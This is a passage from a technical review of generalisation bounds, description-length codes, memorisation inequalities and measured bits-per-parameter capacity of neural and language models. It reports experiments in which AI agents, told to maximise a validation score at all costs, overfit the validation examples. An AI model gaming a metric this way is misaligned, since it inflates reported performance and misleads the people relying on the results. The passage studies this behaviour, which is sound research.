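Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain non-vacuous bounds for small networks in 2017. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues based bounds on the length of a network's compressed code, and in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues tightened these bounds by combining random directions with coarsely rounded numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) emphasises that these guarantees, and later ones for language models, apply to networks with random weights or to compressed versions. We may learn little about the original network from a good bound for the altered one.

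Than and Phan proposed a bound for unaltered networks and reported non-vacuous values for 30 ImageNet classifiers. The random-label experiment shows that the bound cannot be valid as stated. In its simplest version, it adds the same 36.65 percentage points to every network's training error, because that amount depends on how the images are spread out and not on the network. The bound would therefore guarantee a test error of at most 41.5% for the network that fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. But the network's actual error on new images with random labels from 1,000 classes would be 99.9%.

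Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's test error indirectly. They train a simpler stand-in that has a good bound of its own, then count how often the two networks disagree on images that neither has trained on. Whenever the original is wrong, either the stand-in is wrong too or the two disagree, so the original's test error is at most the stand-in's test error plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. They obtain bounds for an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which hold with 99% probability per training run.

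| How the stand-in gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| short code | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| sample compression (the Pick-To-Learn algorithm) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| random training subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| *measured test error of the original* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

All of these bounds are far below the 90% error of guessing, and they apply to the network that a developer would use. However, they explain less about generalisation than they appear to. The short codes in the first row take only 30 or 40 bytes, but they describe an adjustment to a network already trained on 20% of the MNIST training data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data. On CIFAR-10, the bound was best for adjustments so small that they barely improved the pretrained network, if at all. Most of what the stand-in has learned is therefore in the part treated as fixed in advance, and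 the remaining data serve mainly to test it. The best result in the table comes from testing the stand-in on labelled examples it has not seen, with no penalty for complexity.

The same applies to two pretrained language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which Bazinet and colleagues adapted to classify product reviews as positive or negative. The stand-ins added about two kilobytes to frozen pretrained weights, and the bounds on their error were lower than the error rate of guessing. A developer who only wants to certify a classifier would do better with a held-out test set, but description length still matters because it might explain why the test error is low.

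### Short in which code?

Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a short description guarantees that a classifier generalises. They argue that no classifier is short in itself, because its description can be long in a different code. The classical guarantees apply to a class of models restricted in advance, and that class can be small even if each model in it is complicated. They see a gap in explanations that move from the simplicity of a class to the simplicity of a single trained network.

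This objection is partly right, because the bound holds only if the code is fixed before the data are seen. Suppose a network has memorised a thousand coin tosses, and someone then invents a code that describes it with a single 0. The formula would limit the gap to 0.04, but the actual gap is 1/2. When the code is fixed in advance, at most 2^L classifiers have codes of L bits. If L is small, it is unlikely that any of them would fit the sample well by accident, so the guarantee for one short network comes from a guarantee that covers the whole set.

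Wilson accepts that the prior matters but draws a more optimistic conclusion. He argues that a model can represent a huge range of functions and still generalise if its prior favours some of them over others. His example is a polynomial of degree 150, with penalties that rise steeply for the higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. Its ability to fit noise does no harm on structured data, because the bound depends on the function that training found, not on the others it could have found. Wilson holds that such bounds, which are decades old, already describe the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found puzzling.

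Noisy labels show the limits of this explanation. Suppose the source gives a random tenth of all CIFAR-10 images a wrong label, and a network fits all 50,000 training labels anyway. It has to record which labels are wrong and what they are, which takes about 39,000 bits. Even if the rule for the correct labels took no bits to describe, the sharper bound would only guarantee a test error of at most 42%. The best possible test error on labels from this source is 10%, and the actual error could lie anywhere between the two, so we cannot tell from the bound whether fitting the wrong labels did any harm. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that when a network fits noisy labels perfectly, no bound on the gap between training and test error can fall below the noise rate, however much data there is.

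A long code also doesn't prove that a classifier generalises poorly. A program that uses the first-bit rule and stores an unused copy of its training strings is long but makes no errors. The bound guarantees only that a classifier with a short code has a small generalisation gap. Whether training on natural data usually finds functions with short codes is an empirical question.

### Sending the labels without sending the network

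The most direct way to answer this question is to count the bits needed to send the labels, including the bits that describe the network. Suppose Bob already has the images and Alice wants to send him the labels. In a two-part code, she first sends the network's weights, then the labels, encoded using the network's predictions. The total length is the description length of the network plus its training loss summed over all examples.

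Blier and Ollivier found that two-part codes using ordinary networks fail to compress the labels. Sending the CIFAR-10 labels without a network takes 166,000 bits. The weights of an accurate network alone took at least 428 million bits in the usual format, and more than 14 million after the best compression methods then available.

With a prequential code, Alice can send the labels without sending the network's weights. She sends the first few labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same network on them, with the same random seed. Alice uses that network's predictions to encode the next block of labels. Bob decodes the block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the last block. Bob can then train on the full set and obtain the same final network as Alice.

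The example of the thousand strings shows how this code accounts for the length of the model's description. Suppose Bob knows that the rule has the form "copy bit number k" and predicts each label by a vote among the rules that he has not yet ruled out. If 32 of the 64 rules predict the correct first label, Alice needs one bit to send that label, and 32 rules remain. If 20 of those predict the second label correctly, it takes log₂(32/20) = 0.68 bits. By the time only the correct rule is left, Alice has sent a total of log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and she needs no more bits for later labels. Naming the rule at the start would also take 6 bits, so the bits that correct Bob's early predictions take the place of a description of the rule.

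With this method, Blier and Ollivier compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 45,300 bits, 27% of their original size, using a network with 93% test accuracy. They compressed the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of the original size. Random labels cannot be compressed, so these networks must have found real regularities. Deep networks can therefore have short descriptions in this sense, despite their millions of weights.

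These totals include some waste, because a large network trained on very few examples makes confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed about 5,000 images before its running total fell below the length of a direct encoding of the labels. A more serious problem is that a short prequential code, though good evidence that a network generalises, cannot independently explain why it does. As Blier and Ollivier acknowledge, the code's efficiency comes directly from the network's ability to predict, at each stage, labels it has not yet trained on.

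One also cannot put 45,300 bits directly into the bound, because Bob rebuilds the network from the labels and the training images. His code therefore depends on images that were not fixed before the sample was drawn.

### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues looked for the part of the prequential code that describes the network. They defined the prequential regret as

R = prequential code length of the training labels − code length of the same labels under the final network.

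For the first-bit rule, the prequential code takes six bits and the final rule predicts every label with certainty, so the regret is six bits, the description length of the rule. Blier and Ollivier had suggested informally that this difference measures what the weights contain. Yang and colleagues proved a version of the claim. The average regret is at least

I(Y;θ | X),

which is the information that the trained weights θ give about the training labels Y to someone who already has the images X. If training involves no randomness, this equals the entropy of the final weights given the images. The regret therefore puts a ceiling on how many bits about the labels the weights hold, and one can compute it without estimating any distribution over millions of weights.

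The proof assumes that the network gives the true training labels at least as much probability as an observer would who knows the images, the final weights, and how training turns labels into weights. A network that fits its labels perfectly meets this condition, but one that underfits can violate it. Yang and colleagues warn that strong memorisation can violate it too, because the weights may then almost identify the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a deep network, because there is no usable formula for the observer's probabilities.

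Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on test error from the regret, but a test error of 100% is always compatible with this bound, even when the regret is zero. The bound considers a pool of m training and n test examples, and includes a term for specifying which of the C(m+n, m) possible splits was used. Suppose a classifier is right on all m training examples and wrong on all n test examples. A random split of the pool would separate its successes from its errors this way with probability 1/C(m+n, m). That term already allows for exactly this probability, so the bound can't rule out such a classifier.

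The evidence linking regret to generalisation is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues computed the regret for 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each trained on 15,000 images, with different depths, batch sizes and penalties on large weights. The correlation between the regret and the gap between training and test error was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the best bottleneck measure of Kawaguchi and colleagues in the same comparison. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation across 99 networks was also above 0.9. A description length cannot be negative, but the regret was negative for three of those 99 networks, all of which had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

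The high correlations are partly to be expected, because the regret is partly a held-out test. Each block of labels is scored by a network that has not yet trained on it, and about half of the labels are scored by networks that have already trained on roughly half of the data or more. The regret per example is the average loss on unseen examples minus the final training loss, and the gap in loss is also a loss on unseen examples minus the training loss. The regret is a practical way to estimate the gap without setting data aside, but the correlation does not show that short descriptions cause generalisation.

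### A message of 32 tokens

Researchers try many models on the same validation set, a collection of examples reserved for comparing them, and keep the one that does best. In principle, that model may just suit those particular examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied this form of overfitting by directly restricting description length. The experiment used AI agents because a fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier copy's work.

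One agent, the explorer, trained models and received their validation scores for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent summarised the winning strategy, such as the choice of architecture, optimiser and batch size, in a message of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from this message and the training data, without access to the validation set. Across eight tasks, the explorer improved its best score 41 times. In 38 of those cases, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. When the message was empty, the reproducer only matched the explorer's first attempt.

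The description-length bound applies to the message because only the message carries information from the validation set to the reproducer. The number of possible messages therefore limits how well the reproducer's model can be tailored to that set. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, 50,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the model's validation error and true error differ by at most 0.06. This guarantee covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's model may depend on the validation set in ways that the message doesn't capture, although the close match between the two models suggests little such dependence.

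Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on a separate set that the agents never saw. If the extra performance came from memorised validation examples, a short message should not be able to transmit it. Reproducers given 128-token messages fell short of the explorer by more than 5% in all 38 of these cases, but in only 6 of the other 64.

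In another version, the explorer was told only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, it performed about as well as it did with full scores. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible feedback histories up to the seventh improvement, so the bound covers the explorer's own models. On the five classification tasks, the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and all the observed differences fell within them.

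This is the clearest test of the idea so far, because the experimenters set the description length themselves and the prediction could have failed. But it addresses a narrower question than whether trained networks generalise, because the message describes how to train a model and leaves out what the model then learns from the training data. The test also assumes that the agents had not seen the validation examples in their own training. Bertran and colleagues think it unlikely that they had, but cannot rule it out.

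### The inputs are free

Bob has the images from the start in both the two-part code and the prequential code. Alice sends only the labels and as much of the network as Bob needs to predict them. The regret likewise measures how much information the weights give about the labels to someone who already has the images. A network could therefore contain a copy of every training photograph without increasing the code length or the regret, as long as it made the same predictions at every stage as it would without the copies.

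An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits (32 × 32 pixels, each with three eight-bit colour values), while its label takes 3.32 bits. All 50,000 random labels that the network of Zhang and colleagues memorised would fit into the space of seven uncompressed images. An autoregressive model trained on the same photographs has to predict their pixels, so its code must include the bits for the images too.

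## Why does very low training loss force a generative model to store its data?

A generative model's training loss can fall below the entropy of the data source only if the model contains information about its particular training examples. A short proof gives the minimum number of bits of this information the model must contain, and it holds for every architecture and training method.

Let P be the source, H the entropy of one example, and X a training set of n examples drawn independently from P. Training on X produces a model M with an average training loss of L bits per example. An observer who knows P but has not seen X has H(X|P) = nH bits of uncertainty about the training set, since each example takes H bits on average to specify.

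Suppose the observer now receives M. The model gives every possible example a probability, so arithmetic coding turns it into a code, and in this code the training set takes nL bits on average. No code can have an average length below the receiver's uncertainty about the message. The observer's remaining uncertainty, H(X|M,P), is therefore at most nL. Sample-specific information is the drop from the first uncertainty to the second, so

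I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P) ≥ n(H − L).

If the loss is ten bits per example below the entropy on a million examples, the model contains at least ten million bits about them. None of these bits can come from the regularities of the source, because the observer knew P from the start. Morris and colleagues add that a model cannot contain more information about its data than it contains in total, so its average description length must be at least n(H − L).

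H and L are averages over the training sets that the source could have produced, and a single training set can be easy by luck. In the earlier example, the source of the letters A, B, C and D has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. If ten draws all happen to be A, a model that uses the true probabilities has a training loss of only one bit per letter, without storing any data. But if a model is chosen before the data are drawn, the chance that it encodes the training set in at least k fewer bits than the true probabilities need is at most 2^(−k). Saving even 100 bits is therefore practically impossible without information from the training set.

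The inequality gives only a minimum, so a high training loss does not prove that a model has stored nothing. The exact amount stored is n(H − L) + W, where W is how many bits longer the model's own code is than the best code that someone with P and M could construct. For example, a model that contains an unused copy of its training strings can still have a loss equal to the entropy. The first term is then zero, but W equals the size of the whole training set.

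### When the target is only a label

For a classifier, let X stand for the inputs alone and Y for their labels. The same steps, with an observer who already has the inputs, give

I(Y;M|X,P) ≥ n(H(Y|X) − L),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about a label that remains for someone who knows the source and sees the input. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, derived the equation behind this result. They split the expected training loss into the intrinsic uncertainty of the labels, plus two terms that cannot be negative, minus the information about the labels that the weights have memorised. Memorisation is the only term that lowers the loss.

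When the input determines the label, as in the first-bit rule, H(Y|X) is zero and the inequality requires no storage, even at zero training loss. Photographs of clearly recognisable objects nearly meet this condition, although a few are ambiguous or mislabelled.

Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, calculated how a classifier's training error depends on how much information its weights contain about label noise. They gave each MNIST label an 80% chance of being replaced by a random wrong one. Knowing the digit then leaves 3.26 bits of uncertainty about its label. If the weights contain no information about the noise, the classifier gets at least 80% of the noisy training labels wrong on average. If they contain one bit per example, the minimum error falls to 40.5%. To fit all 60,000 labels,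 the weights would need about 195,000 bits of information about the noise.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained networks on these labels. Networks with standard protections against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, soon passed 20% training accuracy, the best possible without memorisation, and did poorly on correctly labelled validation images. The researchers then limited how much label information could reach the weights by using a second network, which never saw the labels, to predict the training signal. With this method, training accuracy stayed at 20% and the network did well on the validation images.

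Achille and Soatto tested the same trade-off by adding to the training loss a penalty of β for each unit of information in the weights. Memorising a random label lowers the original loss by about as much as it raises the information, so it should lower the penalised loss only when β is below 1. They trained three kinds of network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and all three switched abruptly from fitting the labels to not fitting them as β approached 1. With the true labels, a network still fitted the data over a wide range of β above 1, because a rule takes a fixed number of bits however many labels it predicts.

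In another experiment, on 30,000 images, replacing the true labels with entirely random ones raised the measured information by about 4.3 bits per image. The inequality requires at least 3.32 bits. The two figures agree reasonably well, since the measurement is an upper estimate of the information in the weights.

The result of any such count depends on its baseline. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines the total memorisation of a classifier with V possible labels as Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)), which is the number of bits it saves compared with uniform guessing. The maximum for n examples is n log₂ V, and the first-bit rule reaches it on the thousand labelled strings, scoring 1,000 bits. But the rule's sample-specific information is zero. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* expresses this second measure as the model's information about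 the training set minus its information about the source. If the learner did not know in advance which of the 64 bits determines the label, the rule contains six bits about the training set, and all six are also about the source.

### A floor of ten bits

A generative model trained on a thousand random strings, each with 64 bits of entropy, can have a training loss of 64 bits per string without storing anything about them. It must store at least 1,000 bits about the strings to reach a loss of 63 bits, and at least 32,000 to reach 32 bits.

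An unconditional model, which generates strings without a prompt, cannot reach a loss of zero on this training set, because the strings are almost certainly all different and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The average code length is lowest when the model gives each string a probability of 1/1,000. Each string then takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. For n distinct examples, the lowest possible average is log₂ n bits per example.

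To reach that floor, the model must contain at least 1,000 × (64 − 9.97) bits about its training set, or about 54,000. This would take about 15,000 parameters at the capacity Morris and colleagues measured for language models, roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. The exact amount is about 55,500 bits, which is the original 64,000 minus about 8,500 for the order of the strings. Someone who has the model can list all the training strings and lacks only that order. The first-bit rule reaches zero loss on the labels of the same strings without storing any of them.

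Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, explains how such a floor arises when a model predicts one token at a time. The training loss per token equals the empirical entropy plus a divergence that cannot be negative, so the loss cannot fall below this entropy. The empirical entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next token when only its frequencies after each context in the training set are known. A large collection of text repeats many short contexts with different continuations. In Thrampoulidis's example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by "doctor" or "lawyer", and a model cannot be certain of both. In ordinary image classification, each picture appears with one label, so the floor is zero.

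About half of the thousand strings begin with 0 and half with 1, so the first bit takes about one bit to encode even if the model has memorised every string. The same is roughly true of the next few bits. After about a dozen bits, most beginnings match only one training string, so a memorising model can predict the rest with near certainty. Thrampoulidis points out that standard language models give every token a probability above zero, so they can approach the floor but not reach it.

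The floor matters little for long documents. For a million distinct documents, it is 20 bits per document, or 0.02 bits per token if each document is 1,000 tokens long. A large enough language model could therefore bring its training loss per token close to zero, but only by storing nearly all of the text's remaining entropy.

### How much there is to store

The CIFAR-10 photographs show how much the two kinds of target can differ. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) lists lossless compression results for these images in bits per colour value, and each image has 3,072 colour values.

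| What a code has to specify | Bits per image | Bits for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| the label, out of ten | 3.32 | 166,000 |
| the image, with the best model listed (2.37 bits per value) | 7,281 | 364 million |
| the image, in the FLIF file format (4.14 bits per value) | 12,718 | 636 million |
| the image, uncompressed | 24,576 | 1.23 billion |

The three figures for the image are upper limits on its entropy. The lowest assumes that the model had not already trained on the images it compressed. Even so, an image may contain about 2,000 times as many bits as its label, and the image nearly determines the label.

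Nobody knows the entropy of photographs, and an upper limit on it is not enough to apply the inequality, because n(H − L) depends on the entropy itself. A model with a training loss of 6,000 bits per image on CIFAR-10 has stored at least 1,000 bits per image if the entropy is 7,000 bits, but need not have stored anything if the entropy is 5,000 bits. For the equivalent problem in text, Morris and colleagues use a larger model, trained on much more data, to estimate the code length that good knowledge of the source would give. Any regularities that the smaller model has learned but the larger one has missed then count as memorisation.

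Uncertainty about the images' entropy matters much less at very low losses. The lowest possible average training loss on 50,000 distinct images is 15.6 bits per image, so a model with a loss close to that must have stored nearly all of the images' entropy, whether that is 3,000 or 7,000 bits per image.

### Loss on new data

The inequality applies only to training loss. A model that gives every possible example its true probability has the lowest possible test loss, H, and those probabilities contain no information about the training sample. Brown and colleagues give the example of a learner that already knows P. It could ignore the training set and output the best model for P, which would contain no sample-specific information.

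*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes this optimum for sequences from a stationary source, whose statistics do not change over time. The best possible loss per token falls as the context grows, because earlier tokens help identify the kind of text. It then levels off at the entropy rate, the number of bits of new information in each token given all the tokens before it. A perfect language model would therefore still have a substantial loss on high-entropy text, including text it was trained on.

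A real learner has to infer the source from the sample, and some problems may require it to store examples to predict well. That requirement would come from those problems and doesn't follow from the inequality, which would allow a model to match the source perfectly without storing any examples.

A model can also memorise some examples while its average training loss stays above the entropy. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) score each example by how much higher its log probability is under models trained with it than under models trained without it. They applied the score to a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to turn images into short codes and back. On CIFAR-10, the median image had a score equivalent to 140 bits, and the highest scores were around 1,300 bits. In a collection of celebrity portraits, more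 than half of the most memorised images had quite ordinary probabilities under models trained on them, so they would not stand out as outliers.

This score shows how uneven the effect is, but it doesn't directly count stored bits, because an extra example can also improve the model's fit to similar images. Van den Burg and Williams argue that a generative model can memorise in sparsely covered regions and generalise elsewhere, and that memorisation can begin early in training, well before the model would count as overtrained.

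### Isn't a language model also a classifier?

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* notes that a language model is also a multiclass classifier, because it chooses among possible next tokens. A classifier can ignore most of its input, so the contrast between classifiers and generative models might seem to disappear.

A language model can ignore most of its context in any single prediction. Suppose a model has memorised the thousand strings and is about to predict bit 40 of one of them. It needs only about ten bits of context to recognise the string and can discard the other 29. Its representation of the context is therefore highly compressed, even though its parameters contain at least 54,000 bits about the training set.

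But each discarded bit was a target at an earlier step, when the model had to predict it. Over the whole string every bit is a target once, and the uncertainties add up:

H(x₁ … x₆₄) = Σ H(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

A generative model's training targets together make up the data. An image classifier doesn't have to predict the pixels, so it can discard details irrelevant to the label without increasing its loss.

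The label version of the inequality gives the same result. Each string can be treated as 64 classification examples, where the input is the preceding bits and the label is the next bit. The preceding bits don't help predict the next one, so H(Y|X) is one bit per example, and the thousand strings contain 64,000 bits of unpredictable labels. A language model is thus a classifier whose inputs only partly determine the labels, as with the noisy MNIST digits. The objection is correct about the form of the task, but storage depends on the entropy of the targets, so an image classifier that fits random labels has to store them too.

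### The same count as an argument against overfitting

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) used the same bit count to argue for a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a generative model can learn many more parameters than a classifier without overfitting. They reasoned that each training example constrains a classifier's parameters only by the number of bits needed to specify the label, but constrains a generative model's parameters by the number needed to specify the input. They expected underfitting to be the more serious problem with large unlabelled data sets.

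A generative model of the MNIST digits and their labels, with about 1.7 million weights, misclassified 1.25% of the test images. The best comparable networks trained only to classify got about 1.5% wrong, and a support vector machine got 1.4% wrong. None of these methods used any knowledge of how the pixels were arranged. Classifiers that used this knowledge and were also trained on extra, slightly distorted images had error rates as low as 0.4%.

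The two arguments are compatible. Let D be the average description length of the model. Since the model cannot contain more than D bits about its training set, the inequality can be rearranged as

L ≥ H − D/n.

Storing data in a model of D bits can push the training loss on n examples at most D/n bits per example below the entropy. If each weight in the network of Hinton and colleagues held one bit, the model would have 28 bits for each of the 60,000 training examples. A random ten-class label takes about 3.3 bits, so a classifier of this size could memorise every label. A generative model of the same size could use storage to lower the loss by at most 28 bits per image, whereas a 784-pixel image takes 784 bits even at one bit per pixel. Any further reduction must come from regularities that also hold for new digits.

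High-entropy data therefore protect a model of fixed size from overfitting. If the model had 1,000 times as many bits per image, it would lose this protection, and the same entropy would give it far more to memorise. Whether Hinton's argument or the storage inequality better describes a given model depends on how D compares with nH.

The argument is less convincing for classifiers. The network that could memorise 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels still classified 86% of new images correctly after training on the true ones. A small number of bits per example makes overfitting possible but doesn't cause it. *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) makes the related claim that labels limit the features a network can learn from its input, while some generative models have more potential.

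### Classifying with a generative model

A generative model can also classify, so we can compare the two kinds of training on one task. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models to estimate p(x|y), the probability of an input given its label. To classify a new input, they computed this probability for every label, multiplied it by the label's frequency, and chose the label with the largest product. For text, they trained an autoregressive model with the label as the first token. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, and chose the label that gave the lowest denoising error.

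Li and colleagues wanted to know whether such classifiers rely less on spurious cues, features that go with the label in the training data but not everywhere. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair. Very few of the blond people are men, so a classifier that uses gender as a cue can do well overall but fail on blond men. The other four benchmarks pose similar problems, such as tissue slides from a hospital that is missing from the training data. They compared their method with an ordinary classifier and three classifiers designed to resist spurious cues. The hard cases in the table are the group with the lowest accuracy, data from a new setting, or both.

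| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, usual data | Generative classifier, usual data | Ordinary classifier, hard cases | Best non-generative classifier, hard cases | Generative classifier, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (portraits) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
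| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on the hard cases in all five benchmarks, although on CelebA the margin was only half a percentage point. On CivilComments the improvement came with a loss of almost 11 points on the usual data.

Model size may not explain the image results, even though the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest competing network had 26 million. Larger versions of the competing network did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model was the smaller of the two.

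In another control relevant to the argument from bits, Li and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on the comments with the label at the end instead of the beginning. This model had to predict every word and then the label, so each example gave it about as many bits of constraint as the generative classifier got. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% of the same architecture trained only to predict the label. With the label at the beginning, accuracy was 61.4%. Predicting the whole input is therefore not enough to remove the reliance on spurious cues. The model also has to classify by comparing how well each label predicts the input.

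The generative approach is not always better either. Li and colleagues built an artificial task with one reliable feature, one spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. A simple generative method gave the spurious feature almost no weight after 16 training examples, while a standard non-generative method needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both the usual data and the hard cases.

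Li and colleagues explain the difference by the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. Once an ordinary classifier can label most of its training examples with the help of a spurious cue, its loss on them is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes, so training does little to make it learn the reliable features. In the generative classifier for CivilComments, the gradient stayed large and even grew slightly during training. Li and colleagues note that it never reaches zero for an individual example, because the model can always make that example more probable. The model therefore keeps learning after it has found a shortcut. The gradient also keeps pushing the training loss down after the model has learned every regularity in the source, and from then on the loss can only fall if the model stores its examples.

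## How much can a language model store, and what happens when the data exceed it?

A language model's capacity is the most information it can hold about its training data, and it limits how far the model's training loss can fall below the entropy of the source. Morris and colleagues estimated this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also found that memorisation gave way to generalisation when they trained models on more text than the models could store.

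### Memorisation and generalisation in bits

Morris and colleagues divide the information that a trained model M contains about its training set X into unintended memorisation and generalisation. Unintended memorisation, I(X;M|P), is the information specific to the sample. Generalisation is the remainder, I(X;M) − I(X;M|P), which is what the model has learned about the source P.

Both quantities are averages over possible training sets, but an experimenter usually has one training set and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore count bits for each example separately. Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the example, which no algorithm can compute in general. In practice they replace it with code lengths under two models, the trained one and a reference model that stands in for the source:

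memorised bits of x = max(0, log₂ p_M(x) − log₂ p_ref(x)).

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 220 bits, the measured memorisation is zero.

Setting negative values to zero biases the estimate upward when the reference model is imperfect. Two models that predict English equally well overall still differ by a few bits on most sentences, and the formula counts only the sentences that the trained model compresses better. A sentence that was not in the training data can therefore get a positive score.

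### A data set with nothing to learn

Random data avoid this problem because their exact probabilities are known. Morris and colleagues built sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits and each sequence takes 704. As with the thousand random strings, a model can encode a sequence in fewer bits only by storing data.

"How much do language models memorize?" reports experiments on GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, trained on varying numbers of sequences. The models stored nearly all of the small data sets, so the number of memorised bits rose with the amount of data. It then levelled off at a total roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits for each. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bf16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number, and 3.83 in the 32-bit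 format fp32. Doubling the memory for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%.

A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,000 complete sequences of 704 bits each. If the training set has twice as many sequences, the model can store only half of its information, and the average loss cannot fall below about 352 bits per sequence. With 100 times as many, storage can lower the average loss by only about seven bits per sequence.

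In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) reproduced the result on the same kind of sequences. They took a 2.2-million-parameter model pretrained on Wikipedia text and continued training all its weights on random tokens. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, doubling the training time added only a few per cent. Random sequences outside the training set scored less than 0.25 bits each, which confirms that the method measures almost nothing except storage.

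These numbers measure what training achieved, and a model trained with a better method might store more. Code lengths also don't count anything a model stores but doesn't use to predict.

### Why other estimates are lower

Other researchers have reported between half a bit and two bits per parameter. Much of the difference comes from how often each item appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models store two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when the parameters are rounded to eight bits each. Their models, trained on invented biographies, stored two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only one when it appeared 100 times.

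Measured capacity also depends on the rule for counting it. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could recall every one of a set of random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues instead used the largest total amount of information a model stored from any data set, including those too large for it to store completely.

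An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how much a capacity estimate can depend on whether nearly complete recall is required. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights added to a frozen model, for the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The adapter stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences, or about one bit per trainable parameter. With 3,200 sequences, it stored only 54% of the information, but that came to 2.2 bits per parameter.

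*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimates a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The training data were 100,000 strings of 100 random bits. Each string's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the rarest appeared only about 40 times in the longest training runs. A string counted as memorised, and added 100 bits to the total, once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. This threshold can make the total too high, because a string at exactly 90% may account for as few as 53 bits of stored information, or too low, because it excludes anything the model has stored about strings just below 90%.

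*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest single estimate from a comparable method. Its models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example had four random input tokens and one random label, and only the label counted towards the estimate. Training used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and a strong penalty on large weights. Both make memorisation harder. An example's score could also fall below zero, so a confident wrong prediction cancelled bits the model had stored about other examples.

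| Study | Data | Bits per parameter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 | long training, partial storage counts |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | random tokens | 3.0 to 3.95 | 16,000 to 256,000 steps |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1 to 2 | 100 or 1,000 appearances per fact |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 | every fact recalled, larger data sets |
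| Nguyen and colleagues | random bit strings | 0.5 to 1 | unequal repetition, 90% threshold |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.8 | tiny models, strong regularisation |

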